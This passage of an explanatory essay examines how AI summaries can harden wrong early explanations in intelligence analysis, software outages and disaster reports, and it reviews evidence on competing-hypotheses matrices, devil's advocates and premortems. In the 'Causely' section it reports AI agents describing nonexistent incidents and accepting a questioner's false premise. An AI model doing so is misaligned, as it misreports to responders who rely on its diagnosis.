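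The essay predicts several harms. Analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative. They may drift toward the most common interpretation, although their standards call for dissent. Junior analysts may learn less because they talk problems through with a chatbot instead of a mentor. The essay recommends that reports show which parts AI contributed and which prompts produced them. It also recommends continuing to use devil's advocates, using more than one AI model, and auditing cases in which AI led to a mistake.

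The paper offers no measurements of analysts at work. The best support for its concern about authoritative text comes from research in other fields, such as the experiment in which pathologists moved their estimates about halfway toward an AI's. The claim about common interpretations fits the finding that models often leave out minority views when they summarize. The worry about junior analysts is plausible, but the studies of summaries don't address it. Using several models may also help less than it seems. If they all read the same fifty posts repeating one rumor, their agreement adds very little evidence that the rumor is true.

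Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) give the most practical advice in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the US Air Force by the research institute RAND. They examined where and how sensemaking happens in the service, especially when it combines several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. This is narrower than sensemaking in Weick's theory, because analysts are often trying to work out where something is rather than what is going on.

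They reached several conclusions that bear on the 2026 cases:

- Someone has to curate the data. The reports about Minab describe what can happen when a system relies on old data.
- Analysts should learn how an AI system is likely to fail. If they know what its training data lacks, they can anticipate some of its errors.
- Older kinds of AI remain useful. An expert system follows rules that people have written, so a user can see which rule produced an answer. One that compared a manifest with a list of controlled nuclear goods could report "no match" instead of composing a plausible identification.
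- Analysts are tired of new tools. The Air Force should choose a few that fit the way people already work.
- Skills may fade. The Air Force should plan for this, for example by building sets of data on which analysts can practice.

Warren and colleagues published this advice a year before the war with Iran, but it is general enough to fit many failures, so the two cases do little to confirm it. They also analyzed the risks of AI using a hypothetical system, so this part of the study relies on reasoned expectations rather than a record of real errors.

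### More explanations than an analyst has time for

The strongest argument for AI in analysis is that it could help analysts keep more hypotheses under consideration. Methods such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) require comparing every report with every hypothesis, which human analysts rarely have time to do. With 50 reports and eight hypotheses, an analyst would need to make 400 comparisons, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. A model could make a first attempt in minutes.

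The analyst would still have to check part of the result. If two explanations lead the rest and only ten reports distinguish between them, the analyst could check the 20 comparisons between those reports and explanations in 40 minutes. The analysis would at least have covered the other six explanations, which an analyst working alone under a tight deadline might never have considered. AI could therefore reduce premature closure even if it makes some mistakes.

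The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are random. If the model consistently undervalues lone sources, it could drop the correct explanation before the analyst checks anything. According to the June essay in the CIA's journal, models can also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A team that can't test them all may drift from one to the next, like the doctors in Rudolph's simulator.

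The ship case shows how an analyst might use a model in this way with little effort. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and strong alloys, have both nuclear and civilian uses. The analyst could have asked the chatbot what else the cargo might be and which entry in the manifest would distinguish between the possibilities. A chatbot that misidentified the cargo might have answered these questions badly too. But a list of civilian uses would have given the analyst a reason to check the manifest and prompted the report's readers to ask whether anyone had checked it.

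## AI summaries in technical and emergency incident response

Like intelligence analysts, engineers who repair failed software have to choose between explanations under pressure, but the engineers can often test one within minutes. Some of the evidence is direct and comes from real incidents and on-call engineers. Most of it measures how well AI agents diagnose past or simulated failures, which is only indirect evidence of how people act on what the agents write. There is less evidence of either kind for disasters such as floods.

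### An outage from alert to review

For an invented example, suppose that a rail company's app starts to reject ticket purchases one afternoon.

| Time | What happens | What the AI writes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | **Alert.** Monitoring software detects that a fifth of purchases are failing. | A list of similar past incidents, most of which involved the database |
| 14:06 | **Incident channel.** Four engineers join a chat channel and post logs. | A running summary |
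| 14:15 | **First theory.** An engineer sees that the database is slow and posts "probably the database again?" | "Suspected cause: database overload" |
| 15:00 | **Handover.** The four engineers finish their shift, and three others take over. | "Database overload is causing failed purchases. Next step: add capacity." |
| 15:50 | **Fix.** A newcomer finds that a security certificate has expired and renews it. Purchases resume. | "Resolved" |
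| Next day | **Review.** The team works out what went wrong and how to prevent it. | A draft report compiled from the channel and the earlier summaries |

The database was slow because customers whose purchases had failed kept trying again. At 14:20 an engineer had posted that purchases began to fail at 14:00 and that the database slowed down at 14:04. The slowdown therefore couldn't have caused the first failures, but the 15:00 summary left out these times.

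Handover is probably the riskiest time for a mistake like this. A bad summary does little harm at 14:15, because everyone in the channel has seen the question mark and knows that nobody has checked the database. When the new shift takes over at 15:00, they get the theory without its evidence, and the people who could tell them how weak it was have left.

A mistake can also persist after the incident. If the draft review wrongly lists the database as a cause and nobody corrects it, the next alert will include one more past incident that seems to involve the database.

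### Fixation and fresh eyes

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, has long examined with his colleagues why teams stick with a wrong diagnosis. Their 1994 report *Behind Human Error* defines fixation as a failure to revise an assessment or a course of action despite opportunities to do so. The first assessment is often reasonable given the partial information available at the time, but people who fixate later overlook new evidence or explain it away. Fixation differs from premature closure in that it means failing to abandon an explanation, no matter when the team adopted it.

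The report describes three patterns of fixation, which the rail company's engineers could show in different ways:

- "This and nothing else." They add database capacity, see no improvement and add more.
- "Everything but that." They suspect the database, then the network, then the app, but never the certificate. From the outside, this looks much like the drifting doctors in Rudolph's simulator.
- "Everything is O.K." They decide that the monitoring software is faulty and that customers are buying tickets as usual.

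The research behind these patterns comes from operating rooms, aircraft and nuclear plants. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Making peace with “root cause” during anomaly response* (2020) argues that anyone who has worked in software operations will recognize the kind of work that Woods and his coauthor Erik Hollnagel describe.

Fixation is easier to recognize in hindsight than at the time. Complex systems produce many false alarms, and an engineer who investigated every odd reading would never form a coherent picture. *Behind Human Error* warns that it is hard to say afterward which cue should have changed a team's mind.

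According to the same report, breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh point of view. A handover brings in such people. Emily Patterson, who studied shift changes with Woods, made this point to Infection Control Today, saying that the outgoing person may have "fixated on only one possible solution". A handover is therefore both the moment when a weak theory can most easily harden and the best chance to discard it. But a newcomer who first reads "database overload is causing failed purchases" no longer has an entirely fresh view.

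Giving newcomers an AI summary is better than telling them nothing. Patterson and Woods, in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, observed 16 handovers during a shuttle mission and found that missing updates can leave flight controllers unprepared. Ohio State News reports that the controllers mostly updated each other face to face and that their colleagues could listen on an audio feed. A newcomer could ask how sure the outgoing controller was, and someone listening could object. An AI summary makes it possible to skip that conversation, although a team can still use both.

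### Agents that inherit a theory

Researchers have tested how an earlier guess about the cause of an incident affects AI agents, but not how it affects people who take over the incident. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) used 12 past software incidents from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each incident had a short ticket reporting it, and six of the tickets included a guess about the cause.

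One system was a single agent that read each ticket as written. The other first rewrote the ticket to describe only the symptoms. Several AI analysts then worked separately on the rewritten ticket, while another analyst looked for evidence for and against the reporter's guess. Both systems had the same model and data.

In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp beside a forbidden drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The software looked for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search that should have detected the edge. The person who filed the ticket had noticed the speeding and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory. In the second system, an analyst that had never seen the theory found the real fault.

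The rewritten ticket dropped the guess but kept the observation of excess speed. Without that observation, the analyst would have had nothing to trace. A handover summary could likewise keep "the database is slow" and drop "the database is the cause".

Other incidents complicate the case for hiding theories. In one, only the analyst that had received the reporter's guess found the explanation that both human experts gave full marks. In another, the single agent received a misleading theory and mostly ignored it. Even in the ramp incident, the correct explanation came third in the final ranking, because the system ranked explanations higher when several analysts had reached them and only one had found this one.

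The second system located the faulty file in 10 of the 12 incidents and the single agent in 8, a difference that could be due to chance. The second system also cost more to run, at a median of $8.69 per incident against $0.94 for the single agent, so extra computation may explain some of its advantage.

Two Volvo engineers, who could see how their colleagues had fixed each fault, judged whether any of the second system's top three explanations was correct. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in only four. This disagreement is a reason for caution about all research of this kind. Since the engineers disagreed even though they knew the fixes, a team in the middle of an outage can hardly be sure that a summary has named the cause.

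They agreed more easily about the timeline of events that the system also produced. In eight incidents, both thought the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area, including two in which neither accepted any of the explanations. They never judged that a timeline would have misled them. An accurate timeline may therefore be safer to hand over than a proposed cause. In the rail example, a timeline that put 14:00 next to 14:04 would have ruled out the database.

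A much larger experiment suggests that AI agents often fixate on one explanation even when no person has suggested it. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six openly available models. GPT-5 checked a sample of 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of error. Anchoring on one explanation and failing to update a belief were among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. When either error was present, a correct answer was at least 45 percent less likely than when it was absent.

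This doesn't prove that anchoring caused the wrong answers, because a difficult fault could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answers. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best one included the right fault in its top three guesses 36 percent of the time for one software system and 9 percent for a harder one. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but these results can't show whether they will also correct a mistake more readily.

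### Plausible stories from old errors

An AI agent looking for a cause may report one even when nothing is wrong. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four AI agents on a demonstration web shop made of 24 small programs. In the part of the test where the shop was healthy, each agent answered three questions about it, and two of the four agents each described a nonexistent incident in two of their answers.

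One AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, traced connection errors in the logs to a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier and presented this as the cause of a current incident. Another agent's connection test failed because a program was missing from the agent's own working folder. The agent concluded that the shop's checkout was not responding and built an account of several affected services on that mistake. Both agents started from a real error message, so an engineer who checked for the message would have found it.

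The wording of the questions probably contributed to the mistake. Two of the three questions stated that checkout errors were occurring, so the agent had to contradict the person asking. The other two agents always did so, so the mistake is avoidable. If a responder asks "why is the database failing?", some agents are likely to accept the premise.

Dalal and colleagues work for the company that sells the remedy, a continuously updated map of a system's parts and how faults spread between them. With access to the map, one of the two agents stopped inventing incidents, and the other invented them in one of three answers instead of two. These rates are very rough because each agent answered each question only once under each condition. The company had a reason to choose a test its product would pass, but less reason to make up the agents' specific mistakes, which are the more useful part of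 the study.

Some wrong explanations also come with a misleading test. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,300 incidents on Microsoft computers that run AI workloads. In one, a program could not open a network device because the customer had listed the wrong device in a setting. GPT-4o listed faulty hardware as the most likely cause and suggested a standard command to check. On those machines, the command fails inside customers' software containers even when the hardware is fine. An engineer who didn't know this could have run it, seen it fail and become more confident in the wrong explanation.

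Hardware was a reasonable guess, since problems with graphics processors alone accounted for just over half of the incidents. But the model lacked information about an internal restriction that Microsoft's engineers had. TSGuard, the diagnostic system that Yang and colleagues built, addresses this by supplying rules drawn from past incidents and testing explanations one after another. GPT-4o is an old model, but a newer one would also lack this information unless somebody had written it down where the model could read it.

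A third kind of bad explanation says little about the cause. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models asked to infer causes from short incident reports tended to repeat the consequence already in the report and miss its cause. When file uploads failed after a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, one model blamed a "backend service, API, or database" issue. Such an answer is hard to disprove because it covers so many possibilities. In a handover note, it could look like progress and discourage people from asking what had changed.

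### A confidence label that doesn't measure correctness

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) comes closest to studying AI summaries where responders read them. ARGUS is an assistant for diagnosing failures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. When an alert arrives in a company's Slack channel, ARGUS collects logs and measurements, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a diagnosis that appears as a reply. The root cause is near the top, followed by the supporting evidence and then details of which data ARGUS could retrieve, which are hidden until the reader clicks on them.

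Putting the theory before the gaps in its evidence suits someone who has ten seconds, and several of the engineers who tried ARGUS wanted an even shorter summary at the top. But a reader in a hurry may see the theory and never reach the gaps.

Each diagnosis carries a confidence label, which fixed rules calculate from the record of the investigation. If $S$ of the agent's $T$ requests for live data succeeded, the rules use the ratio

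$$R = \frac{S}{T}$$

and the number of other kinds of source that contributed, such as written procedures and similar past incidents. The label is "very high" if every request succeeded ($R = 1$) and at least two other kinds of source contributed. Senja and colleagues adopted these rules because the model's own estimates of its confidence had varied between runs of the same test.

The label therefore measures how smoothly the agent collected evidence, which is different from whether it drew the right conclusion. Senja and colleagues created ten faults on a test system, and ARGUS named the right general cause each time. Reviewers rated eight of the diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct. Applying the published rules to the ten investigations gives these labels:

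| Confidence label | Diagnoses | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both weaker diagnoses received the higher confidence label. Ten cases are too few to conclude that the label is worse than useless, but they show that it can mislead. In the rail example, an agent would report the wrong cause with very high confidence if it retrieved every database measurement and found two similar past incidents and a written procedure.

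Senja and colleagues also interviewed six of the company's engineers. Two found the label useful, and three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One of them feared that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Some suggested lowering the label's confidence level when evidence was missing and never setting it higher than the evidence supported.

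In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a program could not start because the system could not download its files. An automatic cleanup rule at Amazon's cloud service had deleted the files, but ARGUS had no access to Amazon's records. Its diagnosis was incomplete, and it did not mention that the rest of the explanation might lie outside the data it could access.

### What responders gain

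The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults and two to five minutes on routine ones. An engineer with three months at the company could understand a fault in a messaging system that was new to them. Another could judge from a phone whether a night-time alert was worth getting up for.

These are estimates by people assessing a tool developed inside their own organization. Nobody timed their work with and without the tool or counted how often they followed a wrong diagnosis. The other studies don't measure this either, because they time or score AI agents instead of the human teams that use them. Companies still use such tools heavily. Senja and colleagues cite one system, OpenDerisk, that performs more than 60,000 diagnostic runs a day, although that number doesn't show how often responders followed a wrong diagnosis.

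If the estimates are roughly right, AI helps newcomers most, but they are also the least able to notice its mistakes because they have little to compare its diagnosis with. A senior engineer who recognizes a fault from memory needs little help and would probably spot a bad diagnosis. An experienced colleague's check is therefore most valuable on unfamiliar faults, where AI saves the most time.

Teams also benefit from a shared account of the incident. An article in ACM Queue argues that the effort of coordinating with others, which people barely notice on an ordinary day, can overload responders during an outage. If 12 people join an incident and each interrupts an engineer for five minutes to ask what is going on, the engineers lose an hour of work. A running summary can save most of that hour, even if it doesn't identify a cause.

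### Situation reports in disasters

Disaster agencies need shared accounts even more, because their staff work in different places and often in different languages. To build an AI situation report, software collects messages from field teams, official bulletins, news articles and social media posts. It translates them, removes duplicates, and groups the rest by place and topic. A model then writes a few sentences under each fixed heading, such as casualties, damage and access, and a person may check the result. SmartBook, a 2023 research system, did something similar with news articles. It generated questions an analyst might ask about an event and answered them with claims linked to their sources.

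Each of these steps depends on who is able to send a message. Suppose a river floods two valleys overnight. By morning the software has 300 posts from the northern valley, none from the southern one, and a truck driver's report that the road into the southern valley is under water. An AI summary might state that the damage is concentrated in the north. That would match the messages, but the south may be silent either because it is unharmed or because the flood has cut off its phones. Only the driver's report points to the second explanation, and a summary could easily leave it out.

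A polished report can make missing information harder to notice. The AI reports in Kumar's comparison looked about as complete as the human ones, though they lacked most of the official figures. No relief agency acted on the AI reports, so any effect on decisions is inferred.

A wrong theory may also last longer in a disaster than in a software outage. Anyone in an outage's incident channel can post a correction within seconds, but disaster agencies may send their boats north based on one situation report before the next one appears. Sharing one account keeps the agencies from duplicating each other's work, but it also removes the chance that one of them would have gone south based on a different account.

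A person summarizing the same 300 posts could make the same mistake, especially after a night without sleep. Unlike a person, an AI system can check every district for missing reports in seconds, if someone asks it to. A warning such as "No contact with the southern valley since 2 a.m." would fit in any template.

### What a wrong first theory costs

Suppose an AI summary gets a software team working 10 minutes sooner, but one time in five it misleads the team into a wrong theory they would otherwise have avoided. If the team takes 45 minutes to abandon the theory, the expected loss is $0.2 \times 45 = 9$ minutes, so the summary saves only one minute on average. If a quick test exposes the mistake in 10 minutes, the expected loss is only two minutes, and the average saving rises to eight.

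Now suppose a summary saves a flood agency an hour but misleads it just as often, one time in five, and each mistake sends boats to the wrong valley for six hours. The expected loss is $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$ hours, which is more than the time saved. The summary is as accurate as the software team's, but it does more harm because the agency discovers its mistakes later, and because people may die when help is delayed by an hour in a flood.

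Software teams can often quickly test whether the latest update caused a failure by rolling it back, which restores the previous version. If the update was the cause, the service should recover. If it doesn't, the team has lost a few minutes and can install the update again. Settling on an explanation early therefore does little harm, as long as the team treats the rollback as a test and looks for another cause when it fails.

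A successful test can also mislead. In another of the Microsoft incidents that Yang and colleagues describe, restarting a machine cleared an error, but the error returned when the customer's work resumed. The cause was a mismatch between two versions of a driver. A rollback usually restarts the software too, so a recovery doesn't prove that the update was at fault until the service has run normally for a while. Some updates are also hard to reverse, such as those that change how a database stores its records, and rolling back a security patch exposes the system to attackers again. During the November 2026 outages, a bank that feared both hurried patches and an attack could not assume a rollback was safe.

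Responders can sometimes protect people before they know the cause of a problem. *Behind Human Error* describes a heart operation in which the patient's blood pressure fell because a drug was accidentally flowing into the patient. The team did not know this, but they gave the right drugs to raise the pressure, which gave them time to find the cause. They discovered it only when they went to hang another bag of fluid. A software team can similarly move customers to a backup system, and a flood agency can send one boat south while the rest go north.

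Evacuations and military strikes offer fewer chances to reverse or discover a mistake. Nobody can undo a strike, and moving a hospital's patients can kill some of them even if the danger is real. The outcome may not reveal a mistake either. If officials evacuate a town because a summary says a dam is failing, and the dam holds, they may never learn whether the summary was wrong or the town was lucky. Some residents will stay at home the next time.

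## Methods for keeping competing explanations alive

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and companies use several methods to stop a group from settling on one explanation too early. They may have people score the evidence in a table, appoint a critic, or set up a permanent team of skeptics. Researchers have tested the table on working intelligence analysts, but with invented or historical problems. They have tested appointed critics mostly in laboratory groups. None of these experiments used AI summaries or a live crisis, so the evidence is indirect.

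### Eight steps

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts rate how well each item of evidence fits every explanation, then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described the method in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He was concerned that analysts pick a likely explanation and look for evidence that supports it, without noticing that the same evidence supports other explanations too. For example, a fever helps a doctor determine that a patient is ill, but does little to help identify the illness.

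The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, divides the work into eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each explanation.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
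4. Reconsider the explanations, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Rank the explanations by trying to disprove them.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including those that did badly.
8. Name future events that would show the ranking was wrong.

### A matrix for the payment outage

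The managers of the company whose payment service failed one morning could consider a third explanation besides the attack and the faulty update: a failure at the outside supplier that processes its payments. They have five items of evidence. For each explanation, they rate every item from −2 (strongly inconsistent) to +2 (strongly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings.

| Evidence | Attack | Faulty update | Supplier failure |
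|---|---|---|---|
| Payments have been failing all morning | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| There were strange logins overnight | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the servers with the new update have failed | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| The supplier reports normal service | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The update ran on a test server for a week without trouble | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |
| **Total without the item about the servers** | **0** | **−1** | **−1** |

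The faulty update ranks first because it has the least evidence against it. The failing payments fit all three explanations equally well, so the managers can delete that row without changing the ranking. A hundred more customer complaints wouldn't change it either, for the same reason.

Removing the item about the servers, by contrast, moves the attack from second place to first and leaves no evidence against it. Step 6 is meant to catch this kind of dependence, and managers who followed it would have somebody check the engineer's count of the servers. But they can only test items that are in the matrix. If they built it from an AI summary that left out the engineer's report, they could follow all eight steps carefully and still blame an attacker, and the matrix would support that conclusion.

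The matrix also can't score an explanation that nobody listed. If an intruder had tampered with the update before the company installed it, that would explain both the logins and the pattern of failed servers, but this explanation would span two columns.

### What the totals ignore

The strange logins have no effect on the ranking either, which is harder to justify. They are some evidence of an attack, but ACH counts only evidence against an explanation. If $s_i(H)$ is the rating of item $i$ under explanation $H$, the total is

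$$T(H) = \sum_i \min\bigl(0,\; s_i(H)\bigr),$$

so every positive rating counts as zero. Bayes's rule, which the odds calculations for the outbreak and the outage used, also adds up one number per item when written with logarithms:

$$\log P(H \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) = \log P(H) + \sum_i \log P(e_i \mid H) + \text{constant}.$$

Here each item of evidence lowers every explanation's total and favors the explanation whose total it lowers least. The logins would lower the attack explanation's total less than the other two, so they would count as evidence for an attack.

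Bayes's rule also has a starting term, $P(H)$, for how likely each explanation was before any evidence came in. ACH has no such term, so managers can fill in the matrix without considering it. For example, a company that suffers ten failed updates for every attack should start out suspecting the update.

Heuer distrusted supporting evidence because someone with a favorite explanation can usually find plenty of it, and much of it will fit the alternatives too. But step 4 already removes evidence that fits every explanation, so ignoring the support that remains seems wasteful.

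### Trials with analysts

Heuer's chapter calls analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but there was little proof at the time. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early test in 2000, and the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that ACH had shown a significant advantage over less formal approaches. The results seem more mixed than that, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to only one of Folker's two problems.

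That reading comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), which the researchers republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. They recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked in intelligence, and taught half the group to use ACH. Everyone then studied a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. The three possible causes were a crew member's mistake in loading the gun, a spark from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain.

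Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The first two rounds favored the loading mistake and sabotage. The last two contained evidence against all three causes, but the least against friction. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the causes. By the end, average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, and both groups still gave the loading mistake the most points. Cheikes and colleagues found no evidence that ACH reduced anchoring.

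They also measured confirmation bias, here the tendency to give more weight to new evidence if it supports what one already believes. They calculated it as the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause and how strongly that person thought the next round of evidence supported that cause. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias of this kind.

| Participants | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
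| No intelligence experience | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Intelligence experience | 0.18 | 0.30 |

ACH led to a large improvement among people without experience but made no significant difference for those with experience, who had shown little bias to begin with. Each figure rests on only five or seven people, and the statistical test counted every person nine times, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The ACH group also rated each item of evidence as it arrived, while the others rated all 60 items at the end, when they had firmer opinions.

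The most informative trial took place at a British intelligence organization. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, either to use ACH after half a day of training or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and had 12 clues about the man, such as his language, with the percentage of each tribe that each clue described. By Bayes's rule, he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

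| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

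The totals vary because some analysts in the second group did not write down enough to judge. The analysts who used ACH did several things that Heuer wanted, but they were no more likely to find the answer. They neglected the sizes of the tribes, which mattered because the published probabilities imply that the clues alone point about equally to the Conda and to the Acanda, a tribe that makes up only 5 percent of the population.

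The same analysts estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four estimates should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. The average error was also slightly larger with ACH, though neither difference was statistically significant. ACH users were much better at judging which clues were useful, but this didn't make their final estimates more accurate.

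Simply adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100 percent improved accuracy more than the training did. If an analyst's four estimates are 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, they add up to 120, and taking 5 points off each brings the total to 100. This kind of adjustment cut the average error by 35 percent, and averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent. Some of this reduction is arithmetic, because averaging random guesses also brings them closer to the truth. But averaging the analysts' estimates also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random guesses could not do.

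Martha Whitesmith tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the British government teaches its intelligence staff, using a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The method had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. Her 46 participants were 7 intelligence staff and 39 staff and students at King's College London, according to a reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website for annotating documents. A trial of that size would usually detect a large effect but would miss a medium one more than half the time.

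The order in which people see information matters most with AI summaries, because people often read the summary first. Neither the *Iowa* study nor Whitesmith's found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) keeps an early impression from swaying people, although both studies were too small to rule out some protection.

### What the defenders reply

One defense of ACH is that these trials did not test it as Heuer designed it. Only 5 of the 25 British analysts who had learned the method relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as it requires, while most combined evidence for and against. They may have been right to do so. Either way, the organization that trains them can't expect them to follow the method more strictly during a crisis than on a quiet training day with the instructions in front of them. Even official manuals depart from Heuer's design. Dhami and colleagues describe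 a British defense handbook that has analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if the explanation were true and then add up all the scores, which is closer to Bayes's rule than to Heuer's method.

Another reply is that experienced analysts have already learned this lesson. The notes on Hypothesis suggest that Heuer's work may have reduced confirmation bias throughout the profession before anyone ran a trial. This would explain why ACH helped only the novices in the *Iowa* study. If so, the method might be more useful to a hospital or a payment company, whose managers have never heard of Heuer. But a later trial with 191 law students found no benefit, partly because even the students without ACH looked for evidence that could clear the suspect. Only about a third of the students taught ACH reported using the matrix.

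Supporters also value the matrix as a record. Ariel Sheen's *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) repeats the argument that such techniques let others review an analyst's thinking and help agencies work together. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an audit trail. But in the British trial, nine of the 25 analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reviewer who read the matrix would have misunderstood how they had decided.

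Heuer later argued that ACH is especially useful for groups because colleagues can see exactly where they disagree. That is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it. In one small experiment, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias, but the experiment had no comparison groups working without it.

The trials also have a gap that matters a great deal for premature closure. Each one gave participants the explanations. In the British trial, all 25 analysts without ACH identified all four tribes, since the tribes were in the instructions. ACH could therefore show no benefit at its first step, where people have to think of explanations for themselves, and in an ambiguous crisis this may be the step that matters most. The emergency-call manager who never asked what else had changed overnight needed a longer list far more than she needed a better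 way to score it. (AI models can supply such a list, but Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, found that giving them structured techniques, including ACH, improved some models' explanations and made others' worse.)

Given this evidence, a crisis team has little reason to trust the totals at the bottom of a matrix. It is still worth listing the explanations and looking for evidence that distinguishes between them. This takes a few minutes and, in the payment case, leads to the most useful question, which is whether the servers without the update are still working.

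Agencies could also train people to recognize their biases. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested such training on most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that it reduced confirmation bias. However, the trials of ACH show that less confirmation bias does not guarantee a more accurate answer.

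### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Other methods rely on argument instead of scoring. In devil's advocacy, the group assigns one person to argue against its preferred explanation. At the payment company, the advocate might ask why the update caused no trouble in a week of testing. The advocate doesn't have to offer another explanation.

In dialectical inquiry, one group writes down the assumptions behind its explanation, and a second group builds a rival explanation on opposite assumptions. If the first group assumes strange logins were harmless, the second assumes an intruder made them and works out what the intruder would have done next. The groups then debate the two explanations before anyone makes a decision.

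Authentic dissent comes from someone who actually disagrees, so the organization doesn't need a procedure to produce it. It only has to let that person speak, though this can be harder than appointing a devil's advocate.

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Groups that heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that received an expert's recommendation without criticism. Dialectical inquiry showed no such clear advantage. The experiments mostly used students and business cases, so the participants had no jobs or reputations to protect.

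Those experiments compared an appointed critic with no critic. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Some groups included a person who held a minority view and argued for it. In others, the researchers openly asked someone to play devil's advocate. They tested three versions of this role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate, even though the arguments were much the same.

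Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. This is probably because nobody has to persuade an advocate who is only playing a part. The group can answer the objections, feel that it has been thorough, and carry on with more confidence.

The two sets of results are compatible. An appointed critic seems to be better than none, and a sincere one better still. An organization can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can find out who already does, for example by having each person write down a preferred explanation before the meeting. It can then ask whoever is in the minority to speak first. If everyone's view comes from the same AI summary, the organization may have to appoint a critic instead.

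If a team keeps switching between explanations, as the largest group of doctors in Rudolph's simulator did, a critic helps more by asking for a test that would rule one out than by suggesting another.

### The premortem and its 30 percent

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem as a way to test plans. The leader asks the group to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading one reason aloud until the lists run out. The payment company's managers could imagine that it is tomorrow morning, they have removed the update, and payments are still failing, and then write down what they might have missed.

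Participants in the exercise are expected to raise doubts, so a junior engineer can mention the strange logins without seeming disloyal. They also write down their thoughts before discussing them, which keeps the first speaker from anchoring the rest.

Articles about premortems often claim that the technique makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying why a plan might fail. Klein made this claim in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, citing a 1989 study, *Back to the future*, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study does not support the claim. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events and examined the explanations, including how many reasons people gave. They did not check whether the reasons were correct, and could not have done so for events that never happened, so the 30 percent can at most reflect an increase in the number of reasons.

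The main finding was that people gave fuller explanations when they regarded the outcome as certain. Whether they placed it in the past or the future made little difference. So a premortem probably helps because the leader states flatly that the plan has failed. A leader who asks what *might* go wrong loses that benefit.

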